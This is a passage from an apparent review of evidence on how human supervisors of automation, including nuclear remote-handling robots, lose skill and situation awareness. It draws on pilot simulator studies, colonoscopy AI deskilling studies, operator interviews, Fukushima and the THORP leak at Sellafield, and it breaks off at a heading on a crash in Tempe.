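A crew dealing with a stuck valve still has its software, but if the software fails, the crew has to take over the software's work. The supervisor of a nuclear robot can face either problem. If a joint seizes while the planning software still works, the software may help her find a way around it, but if that software crashes, she has to plan the movement herself.

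In a rail signalling experiment, *Impact of Automation* (Balfe and colleagues, 2015) found that workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and that performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. The disruption seems to have been in the traffic rather than in the automation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that automation can help people handle disrupted traffic, but it does not show how they would manage without it.

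Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, any trained hot-cell operator could say that the grip on a can is important, but an operator taking over needs to know whether the gripper is holding the can now. Jamieson and Skraaning respond in their slides that the measure detected differences between scenarios in other experiments. However, it could have detected those differences without measuring knowledge of the plant's current state.

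The remaining objections are that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference in handling failures. The objection about sample size also applies to the meta-analysis, because several of its experiments were small and it counted their non-significant differences as ties.

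In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer each criticism and keep their sceptical conclusion. In a separate reply to Kaber, they say they prefer to build knowledge from prototypes and experiments in realistic settings, and distrust models of doubtful predictive value. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and that it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies there.

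Few experiments have tested how well professional operators take over when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides list six studies from complex work settings, but only two report a result for returning to manual control. Neither of these, the small EDF experiment and a study of air traffic controllers, found an effect. By contrast, the meta-analysis illustrates the trade-off with a simulator study in which airline pilots performed better when automated advice was sound and worse when it was not. Two null results and one positive result, from three different jobs, cannot show whether expertise protects operators when automation fails.

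People who have had no part in a task probably still recover more slowly when they suddenly have to do it. The plutonium experiment supports this for remote handling, but it tested only students, and the failures were announced. Given the disputed evidence, we can't conclude that more automation always makes failures worse or that professionals are immune. We also don't know how long the delay would be for a trained operator, which matters when a site is deciding how much to automate.

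In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson shifted the argument to what counts as a failure. Drawing on airline accidents, they pointed out that automation depends on sensors and other equipment, which can fail while the software works exactly as designed. For example, a sorting robot with a faulty radiation detector would put items in the wrong bin without any error message or clumsy movement. The supervisor would have to doubt the detector's reading before she had any reason to take over. The plutonium experiment used pop-up messages, so it did not test whether a supervisor would do this.

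## Skill loss measured in pilots and doctors

The students who took over from the simulated plutonium robot had all steered it recently. An operator who takes over after a year of watching may also have forgotten part of the job. To look for this kind of loss, some researchers put airline pilots in a simulator and switch off the automation. They can give every pilot the same problem, including problems too dangerous to stage in real life, but one session only shows how well the pilots perform now. Other researchers compare doctors' results in routine care before and after an AI system is introduced. This can show a change over time, but the work itself may have changed too.

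### Sixteen pilots without their computers

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, its flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make, and its flight management computer follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines with and without these aids in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours each on average. A copilot carried out any tasks they delegated but, unlike a normal colleague, did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

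With the autopilot and flight director off, the pilots had to read the instruments and steer by hand. Only two of the 16 said they practised this at least sometimes, yet most did it well. The researchers counted an error when a pilot was more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or when the needle showing distance from the correct course reached the end of its scale. On the way to the airport, pilots flying by hand without the flight director missed 7 of 48 speeds, 5 of 48 altitudes and 1 of 48 courses. With the autopilot on, they missed 4 speeds, 1 altitude and no courses.

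The pilots had more trouble during the busy few minutes when they abandoned a landing and climbed away. They missed 12 of 32 speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions and 2 in the other. The worse result came with the flight director on according to the article's text, but with it off according to the article's table.

Navigation went much worse. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to work out their position from radio beacons and a paper chart, which none of them had practised recently. Only one completed the exercise without an error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must decide whether to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read the correct altitude aloud from the chart but then failed to start a descent.

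All but one of the pilots could still tune in a beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But they failed to look at the chart regularly, work out where they were and decide what came next, all of which the computer normally does for them.

Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots three faulty instruments and disabled the system that would have warned them. In one test, the altimeter on the pilot's own side lagged behind the true altitude while the other altimeters in the cockpit worked. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, and 13 of the 16 diagnosed the fault, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who never checked another altimeter and seven of the 11 who did.

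When the heading indicator was wrong, 15 pilots commented on it but only nine worked out the cause. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. All but one pilot followed the readings until the control column shook, which warns that the aircraft is close to stalling. Half of the pilots set off this warning no more than twice, and the rest did so four to 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because airlines train them on a few familiar faults.

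These pilots were very good at noticing that something was wrong but much worse at identifying the problem before it did harm. They could see their altitude changing, whereas the supervisor of a sorting robot with a faulty detector might have no sign that anything was wrong.

The pilots were clearly better at hand control than at navigation and diagnosis. It is less clear that they had forgotten how to navigate and diagnose, because nobody had given them the same tests earlier in their careers or tested pilots who still navigated by beacon every week. All 16 reported considerable early training in beacon navigation, but three did not report considerable early training in diagnosing instrument problems, so those three may never have been very good at it.

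In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues ran an experiment that included the baseline missing from the 747 study. They trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots kept most of their skill at scanning instruments and moving the controls, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations. The two studies had similar findings, although Mengelkoch's pilots had stopped flying altogether, while the 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year.

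Those 623 hours should have helped if watching the automation keeps mental skills alive. Casner and colleagues suspected that the benefit depends on whether pilots follow what the computer is doing. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (r = 0.76).

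The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the flight lose the skills that the automation replaces. But they measured the pilots' thoughts and errors in the same session, so a pilot who was tired that day could have done badly on both without having lost any skill.

### Why a larger study found worse hand control

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested the manual flying skills of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, with similar numbers of captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Each pilot flew a simulated approach by hand, using an instrument that shows how far the aircraft is from the ideal path to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who made only two or three landings a month, strayed further from the path than short-haul pilots, who made 16 or 17. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or years since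 flight school.

The two studies differ partly because they compared different groups of pilots. All the pilots in the smaller study flew the same type of large aircraft, and almost none practised without the flight director. When nearly all the pilots are equally out of practice, comparing them with each other cannot show how lack of practice affects skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann were able to compare a well-practised group with the others.

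The scoring matters even more, because Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far each pilot strayed, while Casner and colleagues counted only large errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the standard deviation of the needle's position is 25% of the distance to the end of its scale for a practised pilot and 35% for an unpractised one. The unpractised pilot strays 40% further on average, which a study of average deviation would detect with enough pilots. But if the errors follow a bell curve, the unpractised pilot's needle reaches the end of the scale only about 0.4% of the time, and the practised pilot's almost never, so both would probably pass a test that counts only full-scale errors.

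In the smaller study, two of the 16 pilots strayed to the end of the scale for height on approaches they flew by hand without the flight director. With so few pilots, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. The participants were also volunteers, and pilots who feel confident about their flying may be more likely to volunteer for a test of it.

The two results are therefore compatible. Pilots who seldom fly by hand seem to become less precise but mostly stay within limits that matter. Casner and colleagues describe the hand-flying skills as somewhat rusty and recommend more practice without the flight director.

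In remote handling, the effect of skill loss depends on clearance. An operator who has become 40% less precise may still place a can safely every time with 5 cm of clearance on each side, but with 1 cm the same loss could cause frequent collisions. A site that recorded only collisions would learn of the loss after it had begun to cause damage, so it would do better to also record how closely operators follow the intended path.

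*Flying the Needles* is also weaker evidence that automation erodes pilots' skills than its subtitle implies. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared long-haul and short-haul fleets, whose pilots differ in more than how often they use an autopilot. Long-haul pilots land less often, fly different aircraft and cross more time zones. The researchers selected pilots at random within each fleet but could not assign them to fleets at random. Their results are good evidence that pilots with little recent practice are less precise, but only indirect evidence about why. The cause of the lack of practice may not matter much for robot supervisors, though. Even two or three landings a month is more practice than the operators of an automated glovebox line might get in a year.

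### Pilots who had stopped flying

Sites may also want to call on former robot operators who have moved to other work. In a relevant US transport department study, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), 24 pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 or Airbus A320 flew seven simulated scenarios. Eight met the legal requirement for recent experience, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier.

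Pilots appeared to forget more about how the flight computer and autopilot work, and what their mode displays mean, than about other subjects. Among mental skills, gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed to fade more than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away for more than a year did the more vulnerable things slightly less often.

These differences are tentative. With eight people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences. It also compared different people instead of following the same people over time, and the researchers concluded that time away was not the only cause of the lower performance.

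Still, the pattern differs from the plutonium experiment, where prediction was the part of situation awareness that varied reliably with the level of automation. A person who is out of the loop has lost track of the current job, while someone who is out of practice may be slower to collect the right information but predict well enough once they have it. If so, a returning hot-cell operator might need help finding the relevant camera and sensor readings, and a supervisor who has been in the room all day might need help predicting the arm's next move.

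The study provides little evidence about that supervisor's own skills. Someone who watches a robot every day keeps seeing its displays and modes, while the returning pilots had not kept seeing theirs. But that person may go just as long without moving the arm as the pilots went without flying.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Unlike simulators, hospital records can, at least in principle, show whether people's ordinary work gets worse. In a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel and watches a screen for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

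Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, analysed records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark suspected growths on the screen. After the software arrived in late 2021, it was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with those from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to the software.

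The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After they started, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

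The fall did not appear in the most serious findings. The doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and found cancer in eight examinations after the change compared with six before it. These findings are too rare for the study to rule out a decline, but the missed growths may have been mostly small.

Researchers call this kind of decline deskilling, but the doctors are unlikely to have simply forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They had decades of experience, and in the three months after AI arrived they practised every week and did nearly half of their diagnostic examinations without it.

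The doctors may instead have changed how they visually searched the colon. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. Their paper cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If doctors kept that habit when the AI was off, the problem is closer to automation complacency than to skill loss, and extra practice might not fix it.

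### Why the comparison cannot show that AI was the cause

Budzyń and colleagues used the three months before the AI software arrived to estimate how many adenomas the same doctors would have found in the later months without it. Anything else that changed at about the same time could therefore look like an effect of AI.

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. People from the waiting list may simply have had fewer adenomas.

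The researchers argue that the fall is more notable because the later group had more men and more sedation, both of which usually raise detection. This is only partly convincing, because the later patients were also younger, which would tend to lower detection, and sedation made no significant difference in the study's own data.

In the later period, doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was more than they found without it in the same months, but less than they had found without it in the earlier period. The software may have partly made up for a decline in the doctors' performance. But the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which could also explain why detection was lower both with and without AI.

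A comparison group would help to separate these explanations, but the Polish study had none. If the detection rate at similar centres that had never introduced AI had also fallen, from 28% to 25%, AI would account for about three of the six points. If their rate had fallen by six points, there would be no sign of an effect of AI.

The four centres it did have differed widely. Figures for the later period follow from the published totals.

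| Centre | Before AI | After AI, without using it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |
| **All** | **28.4% (226 of 795)** | **22.4% (145 of 648)** | **−6.0** |

Detection fell at all four centres, which supports a real effect, but it fell most at Centre 3, where it had been highest. A centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will usually have a lower rate in the next, regardless of any new equipment. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. At the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2% (p ≈ 0.08 in a simple test). Excluding the most extreme centre after seeing the results is not a fair test of the whole study, but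 it shows how much the headline figure depends on one centre.

The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences between patients probably remain after the adjustments. She points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. She also finds it unclear whether every later patient examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. The doctors' overall detection rate without AI, 25.7%, was well below the American target of 35%, so the results may not apply to doctors whose detection rates start higher.

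Other critics accept the result but dispute what it means. In a letter to the journal with the same title as the original study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and regard it as unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. The argument is reasonable, but the Polish records contain no measure of those other tasks, so nobody can tell whether the doctors got better at them.

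Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a comment calling the colonoscopy study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori are more cautious in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents. They say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question, and call for rigorous trials. They also say Haslbeck and Hoermann found a similar effect in pilots. The parallel is loose, because the long-haul pilots had done far fewer landings than the short-haul pilots, while the doctors were still doing colonoscopies regularly.

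### Later studies of the same question

Two other studies followed doctors for longer and found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, after matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. The study included 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had already been finding adenomas in at least a quarter of patients got better at working without AI, and the others did not change significantly.

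Over three years, doctors can improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a modest loss of skill caused by AI. All the doctors worked at one centre, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the software. The study is therefore some evidence against large, lasting declines, but it cannot show how well the doctors would have performed if they had never used AI.

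It also prompted a dispute about what the detection rate measures. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found more serious lesions without AI. In two matched groups of 2,356 patients each, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East suggest that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so large that the software would make little difference to whether a doctor saw them. The team concludes that the groups probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

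The reply is plausible, but Henry and East have identified a real weakness in the measure, which gives a doctor the same credit for finding one tiny adenoma as for finding a large one. A waste site would have the same problem if it measured the share of errors its supervisors caught and counted a misplaced piece of barely contaminated scrap the same as a strong gamma source in the low-level bin.

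In the most useful follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth he or she judged to be 5 mm or larger, rather than counting adenomas confirmed in a laboratory.

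| Share of examinations with a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | While using AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, and of the six experienced doctors, three found more growths and three found fewer. These results don't rule out some harm. In the researchers' model, the confidence interval for the experienced group runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. That narrowly excludes a relative fall as large as the one in Poland, but the two studies counted different things.

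The result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their first-phase and last-phase examinations were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have offset some skill loss. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations after AI was removed.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their results with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Reliance on AI might make doctors less attentive on days without it, and this effect might disappear once they know that the AI is not coming back. Mori co-wrote both studies and so is unlikely to be biased against the Polish result. But a change in patients could also explain the Polish decline, and this simpler explanation fits the Norwegian results just as well.

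If the effect is real and depends on switching back and forth, it would matter for robots with variable autonomy, whose operators steer for part of a job and watch for the rest. They might carry a supervisor's relaxed attention into the parts they steer. A hospital trial could test for the effect by randomly assigning doctors, not just days, to work with or without AI, then measuring everyone's performance without AI over the same months.

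### What carries over to remote handling

None of these studies tested operators who had moved from handling hazardous material to watching a robot do it. A doctor performing a colonoscopy, like an operator doing remote handling, steers an instrument inside a space she can see only on a screen. But the software took over only part of the searching and none of the steering, so the colonoscopy results are relevant to how well a supervisor spots errors, not to how well she would control a robot arm.

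The 747 pilots are a closer match to robot supervisors because their automation does much of the steering and navigation. Like the first generation of robot supervisors, they also learned the job with less automation. They had spent about a quarter of their flying hours in aircraft without a flight management computer, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back on basic training. A teleoperator who becomes a supervisor might keep her manual control skills as well as these pilots did, but a recruit who has only supervised would have much less manual skill to keep.

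Even the former teleoperator may be worse off than a pilot. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off, and every flight gave them all some reason to use the controls. At a site with a very reliable robot, she might not move the arm for a year unless someone arranged it. When she took over, she would probably still steer adequately, though less precisely. She would probably have more trouble working out what the robot had been doing, which camera or sensor to trust and what to do next. This fits the general finding that mental skills fade more than physical ones, although nobody has shown how large the difference would be in a hot cell.

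A site could not tell from its own work records whether its operators were losing skill. The Polish study needed 1,443 examinations to estimate a fall of six percentage points, and the true figure could still have been anywhere from under two points to more than ten. If operators took over from a robot 30 times in several years and succeeded 27 times, their true success rate could be anything from about 73% to 98%, and the site could not detect a decline between the early takeovers and the late ones.

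Simulators or mock-ups are therefore the only practical way to measure skill in rare takeovers. A useful study would test teleoperators before they become supervisors and retest them after, say, three, six and twelve months, alongside colleagues who have kept steering. Some tests should include a faulty sensor with no alarm, because the ability to notice and diagnose faults may decline most. Operators should get no warning, because practising first would restore some of the skill being measured. One airline study described by the Flight Safety Foundation used such "first look" results, from pilots who flew a manoeuvre without a briefing.

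The sorting project at Oldbury could do this by testing the people who steer the arms on trial there before any of them starts supervising the autonomous system. The site would then have the baseline that the 747 study lacked.

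## Operators' accounts and accident investigations

Hardly anyone yet supervises an autonomous robot that handles hazardous material. Nearly all the people who can describe robot work at dangerous sites steer their machines directly, so they can say which parts of the job they would leave to an autonomous robot, but not what it is like to watch one for months. A leak at a British reprocessing plant and a fatal crash in Arizona, both well investigated, show what can happen when people stop watching closely, although neither involved a robot handling hazardous material.

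### What operators would let a robot do

The fullest set of interviews is in *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (2023), a University of Bristol study supported by the space company Thales Alenia Space. The researchers interviewed 13 people who regularly operated remote arms: four in nuclear reactor maintenance, three underwater, three in bomb disposal and three in surgery. They recruited participants through social media, emails and professional mailing lists, so site owners probably had little say in who was interviewed.

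The nuclear operators were comfortable with pre-programmed movements that carry the arm through open space, but wanted full control once it touched something. One gave the example of screwing on a nut, where the operator has to feel at the start whether the threads have crossed. Another trusted the pre-programmed movements because a colleague had written each one and a second person had checked it before release.

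That kind of trust would be hard to extend to a sorting robot. The robot would plan a new movement for every piece of scrap, so nobody could check the movements in advance. Operators would have to approve each plan as it appeared or trust the planning software as a whole. Sorting is also largely touching and gripping, so the robot would take over the part of the job that these operators most wanted to keep.

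Most of their work involved no time pressure, because the reactor's layout was known and loose objects were tied down. But an operator can lose track of which way is down after someone rotates a camera view. If he then switches force feedback back on without bracing against the arm's weight, the arm falls, and he has less than a second to prevent a collision. A supervisor who took over in the middle of a job could easily make the same mistake.

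Bomb-disposal operators described a similar problem with opening car doors. The robot's grip can slip as the door swings open, and the operator has to respond within a second, but a wireless link can delay the picture by one or two seconds. One team taped a crowbar to the robot and used it to hook the door open.

The researchers also scored what operators said they needed to trust a system. A "must have" earned three points, a "should have" two and a "could have" one, while a feature that an operator rejected lost three. They then averaged the points across operators. Across the four fields, the only requirement to average more than two was a thorough engineering understanding of what the system can and cannot do. Surgeons were the exception, as they relied on the supplier's engineers for this. Operators also wanted fault messages to give the cause, for example that a motor was overheating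 because they were gripping too hard.

This ranking is awkward for developers who hope assistive software will reduce the need for training. However, the scores measure what makes operators trust a machine, and the study did not test whether operators with more engineering knowledge make fewer mistakes. The study was also about arms that a person steers directly, and operators might want different things from a robot that plans its own movements.

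Alperen Kenan, Paul Bremner and Manuel Giuliani presented a more specifically nuclear study, *Robot teleoperation design requirements from end users in nuclear facilities*, at a robotics conference in 2025. A 2026 paper by Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, lists three of the study's requirements: the whole team should be able to see the information, the display should show the status of the job without distracting anyone, and operators should have more than one camera view. This summary omits the number of end users who took part, so readers cannot tell from it how widely they shared these concerns.

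Kenan and colleagues also cite the 2025 study's observation that each robot in a critical mission usually has its own operator or team. Fan-out calculations estimate how many robots one person can manage, but these sites often need several people for one robot. Steering is part of the reason. García Cárdenas and colleagues, drawing on the same end-user study, note that joystick users have to memorise what the buttons do, watch a separate screen and convert the angle of the stick into the speed of the arm.

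Kenan's research is part of RAICAM, a European doctoral network with four industrial partners, including Sellafield Ltd (Kenan, Sadeghi Kordkheili and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons learned from the RAICAM doctoral network research sprints and field demonstrations*). The connection helps researchers learn what sites need, but it is also a reason to look for independent evidence that the requirements are the right ones.

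The 2026 experiment provides some evidence for the first requirement. Sixteen people worked in pairs in a simulated nuclear power station, one driving a ground robot and the other flying a drone. Pairs sitting together finished the mission in 293 seconds on average when they shared a display and 385 seconds when each saw only their own. Sharing the display did not significantly change their workload. But among pairs with a shared display, the average workload score on the NASA-TLX scale was 38 when partners sat together and 58 when they sat apart. Having a colleague in the room may therefore reduce workload in a way that a shared display does not, although the participants were not professional operators and the robots needed constant steering.

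*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) describes a field exercise with KHG, Germany's nuclear response organisation, whose staff put reliability first and wanted robots that would run on request, around the clock. The researchers also noticed that operators had to control a complicated arm while working out what was happening around it. A second robot helped by showing the first from another angle.

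### Statements from Sellafield

Published statements by named Sellafield operators are few and generally favourable. One, from former apprentice Ashley Pitman, appears in *Despite use of robots, we still need people to decommission nuclear sites*, a Nuclear Decommissioning Authority article that encourages readers to join the industry. Pitman drove a remotely operated vehicle in one of Sellafield's most hazardous storage ponds. He trained in a clean test tank until the person responsible for signing him off was satisfied. He said the work took a lot of concentration and that "you have to treat the screen like it is your eyes."

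Pitman was one of only two fully trained operators for the vehicles in that pond, so if one was ill, the other had no trained colleague to relieve him. His account supports the experiments that found steering demanding, but it doesn't show how well he would concentrate if the vehicle drove itself.

Another operator, Paul Lupton, describes work at Sellafield in the trade-magazine article *Rise of the robots* (Davis, 2024). Before the site used the four-legged robot Spot, he says, two people would enter a contaminated area with up to seven others in support, and preparation could take four hours for one hour's work. If all nine were busy throughout, that hour of work required up to 45 hours of labour. With Spot, he says, staff work for an hour and then recharge the battery.

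Lupton has "no complaints about sitting down in a safe environment", but he misses the hard work. The second remark is probably more informative, because it doesn't help promote the robots. A site owner has little reason to publicise an operator who finds the new job dull, so the absence of such complaints is weak evidence that operators are content.

Most of Davis's article comes from a representative of KUKA, which makes industrial robots. The representative says people who bolt lids onto waste containers often miss bolts or leave them loose because the work is boring. He has an obvious interest in favoring the robot. A lid can have 48 bolts, and KUKA's robot raises an alarm when one does not tighten properly. If boredom causes these mistakes, a person watching the robot tighten 48 bolts would probably be bored too. The alarm makes supervising the robot workable, as long as the torque sensor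 is accurate.

Sellafield users told Nuclear Engineering International that a new operator needs three days to learn a four-legged robot's controls and up to two weeks to use it confidently. Two weeks of training may be enough to steer the robot through a normal job, but not necessarily to rescue one that has got stuck.

### Why workers drove the Fukushima robots by hand

After the tsunami of March 2011 caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, the plant's own workers had to operate robots built for the military. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes how, after only brief training, they drove the robots for many hours in protective suits, sometimes with radiation alarms sounding. Part of this account comes from an anonymous operator's blog, which the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum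 reported. The blog is valuable because no company chose its author, but it describes only one person's experience.

Some of the robots could do certain tasks autonomously, yet the workers controlled every movement themselves. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust, which they consider typical of industries where mistakes have very serious consequences. They say disaster teams also avoid autonomy because wrecked buildings are unpredictable and some decisions require human judgement based on incomplete information.

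Workers who had never seen the autonomous functions succeed in a building full of rubble had little reason to trust them there. They also had good reason to avoid losing a robot. In October 2011, a robot called Quince had to stay inside one of the reactor buildings after its communication cable failed.

A sensible worker could demand a lot of evidence before accepting autonomous driving. In an invented example, autonomous driving saves 20 minutes per mission, while a stranded robot delays the work by two weeks. Autonomy is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of stranding the robot. If manual driving almost never strands it, engineers would need about 3,000 autonomous missions without a stranding to be 95% confident that the risk was below that level, and nobody had such a record for Fukushima.

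The workers' distrust there may therefore have been a sound response to missing evidence. An older paper, *Challenges of telerobotics in a nuclear environment*, identifies unproven reliability as one of the main reasons the industry in general was slow to adopt advanced functions. But driving by hand for hours in a protective suit is risky too, since a tired driver can also strand a robot. The workers might have done better using autonomy if they had had more training or if it had been limited to easy stretches of corridor.

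Evidence may not be enough to change people's habits, however. In earlier experiments by Chiou and colleagues, people could switch a robot between manual and autonomous driving at any time. They switched partly in response to the situation and the robot's performance, but they also tended to return to the mode they preferred. Even if a site installs a reliable autonomous mode, some operators might still steer by hand and others might leave the robot alone too long.

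### What investigators can learn from a failure

Interviews record what operators think they do, while accident investigators can often use alarm logs, laboratory results and video to establish what operators did. Investigators can put this evidence in chronological order to show which signs were available, who had them and how long there was to act. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen in a particular way.

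Accident investigations can't show how often supervisors are distracted or how often distraction leads to an accident. Suppose that five of 10,000 supervised shifts end in an accident, and that the supervisor was distracted in all five. If supervisors were distracted on 4,000 shifts, one distracted shift in 800 ended in an accident; if they were distracted on only ten, one in two did. Investigators who examined only the five accidents would write the same reports in both cases.

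Successful supervision also leaves fewer records than failure does. A supervisor who sees a can slipping and stops the arm may write a line in a log, but no national agency will conduct a year-long investigation. Accident investigators know the outcome, so a warning that was one of hundreds at the time can look unmistakable afterwards.

### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield dissolved used nuclear fuel in nitric acid to recover uranium and plutonium. Staff weighed the resulting solution in tanks suspended inside a sealed concrete cell. Nobody could enter the cell, so staff depended on instruments, samples and cameras.

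British Nuclear Group, which ran the site, held its own board of inquiry into the leak in 2005, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the nuclear regulator, published a report on it in 2007. Both had an interest in the outcome, because the company operated the plant and HSE had been inspecting it, but they agreed on the main failings.

A pipe connected to one of the tanks probably began to fail by July 2004 and broke completely around January 2005. The tank could move during operation, and the movement fatigued the metal. Staff discovered the leak in April 2005, after the department that accounts for nuclear material found too much missing. A camera inspection showed the broken pipe, and the company notified HSE on 20 April. By then about 83 cubic metres of liquor, containing around 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, had collected on the cell floor. The cell's steel lining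 held the liquor, and nobody was hurt.

Staff had three kinds of evidence of a leak before the camera went in. An instrument measured the liquid level in the sump, the low point where leaks collect, but it was unreliable and people had got used to ignoring its alarms. Samples from the sump had contained uranium. The material accounts showed a growing gap between the amount of material that had entered the plant and the amount staff could measure further on.

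Each sign had a more ordinary explanation, such as a bad instrument or a measurement error, but together they were much stronger evidence of a leak. As an invented example, say the staff initially put the chance of a leak at one in 1,000. Say the odd level readings were three times as likely with a leak as without one, and the uranium in the sump and the missing material were each 20 times as likely. Any one of these signs would leave the chance of a leak at 2% or less. If they were independent, all three would raise it to about 55%.

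That calculation depends heavily on the starting estimate. If staff had thought a leak was a one-in-a-million event, the same three signs would have raised the chance to only about 0.1%. The company's inquiry found a similar attitude, describing a "new plant" culture in which people believed THORP's design was too good for such a leak to happen. HSE also concluded that staff did not treat a leak as a credible explanation until the evidence was overwhelming.

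HSE also found that it had become normal at the plant to ignore alarms, depart from operating instructions and leave safety equipment in poor working order. British Nuclear Group pleaded guilty to breaching its site licence, and a court fined it £500,000 in 2006.

The vigilance decrement explains little of this, because the signs lasted for months and rested staff came on shift every day. Automation complacency fits better, but here it involved a whole organisation, and the evidence was spread among people in the control room, the laboratory and the accounts department. A robot that put intermediate-level waste in the low-level bin could leave similarly scattered evidence, such as a slightly high radiation reading on a full container and an unexpectedly low count in the intermediate-level bin, and the person watching the arm might see neither.

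### The crash in Tempe

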